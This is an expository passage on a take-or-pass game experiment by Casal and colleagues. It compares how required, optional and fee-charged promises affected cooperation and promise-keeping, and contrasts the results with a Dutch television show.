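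Five players move in order, and each can take or pass. The game ends when someone takes. That player earns 10 points in first position, 20 in second, and so on up to 50 in fifth, and everyone else earns 5. If all five pass, each earns 30. A selfish fifth player would take, to earn 50 rather than 30. The fourth, expecting this, would take 40 rather than end up with 5, and the same reasoning leads the first player to take 10 at once. Each participant decided what to do if their turn came.

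In three of the four versions, every player except the first could send a message to the player just before them. The message was either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". One version required players to send a message, another let them stay silent, and a third charged them 5 points for sending one.

| | No messages | Required | Optional | Optional, 5-point fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who promised to pass | | 81% | 60% | 27% |
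| Senders who stayed silent | | | 29% | 68% |
| Promises to pass that players kept | | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Silent players who passed | | | 39% | 52% |
| All players who passed | 61% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| Groups in which all five would pass | 7.2% | 14.6% | 10.4% | 7.6% |

In the optional version, players who promised to pass passed twice as often as those who stayed silent. But players overall did not pass significantly more often than without messages, as in the example at the start of this section, where promises only revealed who would cooperate. When everyone had to send a message, cooperation rose significantly, from 61% to 69%. Selection can't explain this increase, because every player had to choose between the two promises.

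The figures also give a rough estimate of how often people passed when they promised to do so only because they had to send a message. If the 60% who promised voluntarily would have kept their word at the same rate when messages were required, the additional promisers passed about 68% of the time. These people would otherwise have stayed silent or promised to take, and if the requirement had changed only their message, they would have passed about 44% of the time. The difference suggests that promising changed what some of them did, but the estimate relies on comparing the required and optional versions, in which overall cooperation differed by only 5 points.

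Part of the effect may come from receiving promises. Between 75% and 80% of players who received a promise to pass then passed, compared with about 60% of those whose successor stayed silent. When everyone had to send a message, more players were reassured this way. Making a promise also seems to matter, because the last player in the chain receives no message, and Casal and colleagues report that without promises cooperation dropped markedly in the later positions, where the temptation was greatest.

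Casal and colleagues found that players responded in much the same way to required promises, voluntary promises and promises that someone had paid to make, and that senders kept all three about equally often. The researchers had expected players to trust voluntary promises more than required ones, and paid-for promises most of all. The fee mostly discouraged people from promising, including many who intended to pass.

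Required promises may have worked because people want to act consistently with what they have declared, or because they took the requirement as a hint that cooperating is the right thing to do. The second would be an effect of the instructions rather than of the promise.

The result seems to contradict the findings from the Dutch television show, where prompted promises did not predict sharing. One difference is that the Trento experiment required people to speak but not to promise cooperation. Players who intended to take could say so anonymously and without embarrassment, and 19% of them promised to take. When a host asks a contestant for a promise in front of an audience, the contestant cannot comfortably refuse, so a defector is more likely to lie.
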